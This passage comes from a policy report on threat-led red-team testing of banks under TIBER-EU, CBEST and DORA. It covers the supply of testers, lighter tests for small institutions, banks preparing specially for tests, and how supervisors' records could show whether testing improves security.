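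That is not a very large number, but each team needs a manager with five years' experience, and significant banks can't use their own staff. Other institutions covered by DORA, and firms tested under CBEST, may want the same people, and many banks will start at about the same time.

The European rules partly ease the shortage of testers by letting less important institutions use internal testers and by making exceptions to the hiring criteria. But the exceptions allow testers with less experience, which could make the test worse. Denmark took a different approach with Danmarks Nationalbank's *Tender for a Framework Agreement on the delivery of TIBER-DK related services*. Such an agreement can secure providers in advance and spare each bank a separate search.

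The Bank of England asks firms to use a different provider for each test, and regulators will question firms that don't. A new red team may notice what the last one overlooked, but the firm has to find another qualified company that is available at the right time.

### Smaller firms and preparation for the test

Most small institutions never have to undergo a threat-led test, although criminals attack them too. Supervisors have responded with lighter tests. Kitahara reports that the attack in Britain's STAR-FS takes four to six weeks, compared with up to 14 weeks in CBEST. The Dutch central bank introduced a framework called ART in 2024 for institutions that aren't ready for a full TIBER test or don't fall under DORA's testing duty.

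In its 2024 business year, Japan's supervisor guided several regional institutions through tests, identified threats they had in common, and told other regional institutions about the weaknesses the tests had revealed. Sharing findings makes sense where the same gangs threaten similar banks. But Kitahara warns that a test based only on general intelligence can miss the threats a particular institution faces. A shared report could describe the gangs, so that each bank would pay only for research into its own leaked passwords and exposed systems.

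A bank can also prepare for the test instead of for attackers. Lindhafen's board knows that a red team is coming more than seven months before the simulated attack. The bank could hire extra analysts for the year and let them go afterwards. Some Japanese institutions went further and warned their defenders about the simulated attack. In another case, managers were told only that the results "were favorable", although the test had found weaknesses that could seriously affect the business.

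To discourage banks from preparing specially for a test, the European rules keep the blue team unaware of it, let the red team choose its route and set no pass mark. Some preparation is still useful, since patches installed for a test also keep criminals out. The benefit disappears if the bank lets its defences slip afterwards, which supervisors could check by comparing its patching times and staffing during the test with those a year later.

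### Data that could answer the question

Authorities already hold much of the data needed to evaluate threat-led tests. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU* guidance (2025), each test summary includes the red team's results, any leg-ups and what the blue team detected. This information is more useful than incident counts because every test produces it, whereas a bank may go years without a serious breach.

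| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Test summaries | The authority leading the test | Whether a bank detects more, and the red team needs more help, in a later test |
| Remediation plans | The authority leading the test and the bank's supervisors | Which weaknesses return after the bank has reported them repaired |
| Major incident reports | National authorities, the ESAs and the ECB | Whether real intruders used a weakness that a test had already found |
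| CBEST results since 2014 | The British regulators | How the same firm performed over several tests |

The British regulators could probably start soonest. After twelve years, some firms may have had three or four tests.

Two tests of one bank are hard to compare if the scenarios and the red team have changed. Authorities could partly solve this by repeating one old scenario. At Lindhafen's next test, in 2030, the red team could again log in with a stolen administrator password. If the analysts noticed the theft within an hour instead of eight days, the bank would have improved in that respect, even if a much stronger AI attacker defeated it in a new scenario.

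Pooling the records would create a valuable target for criminals. For a study, authorities could remove the names of banks and systems and keep only coded entries, such as the hours until detection, the number of leg-ups, the type of root cause and the repair date.

Authorities could also create a comparison group during the first round of compulsory tests. DORA lets them shorten the interval between tests, so they could choose a few banks by lot from those already tested and ask them to repeat the exercise while other banks have their first test. If both groups faced the same scenario and the banks on their second test did clearly better, that would be good evidence that the first test had helped. This comparison would be harder to make later, because few comparable untested banks will remain once every bank on the list has had its first test.
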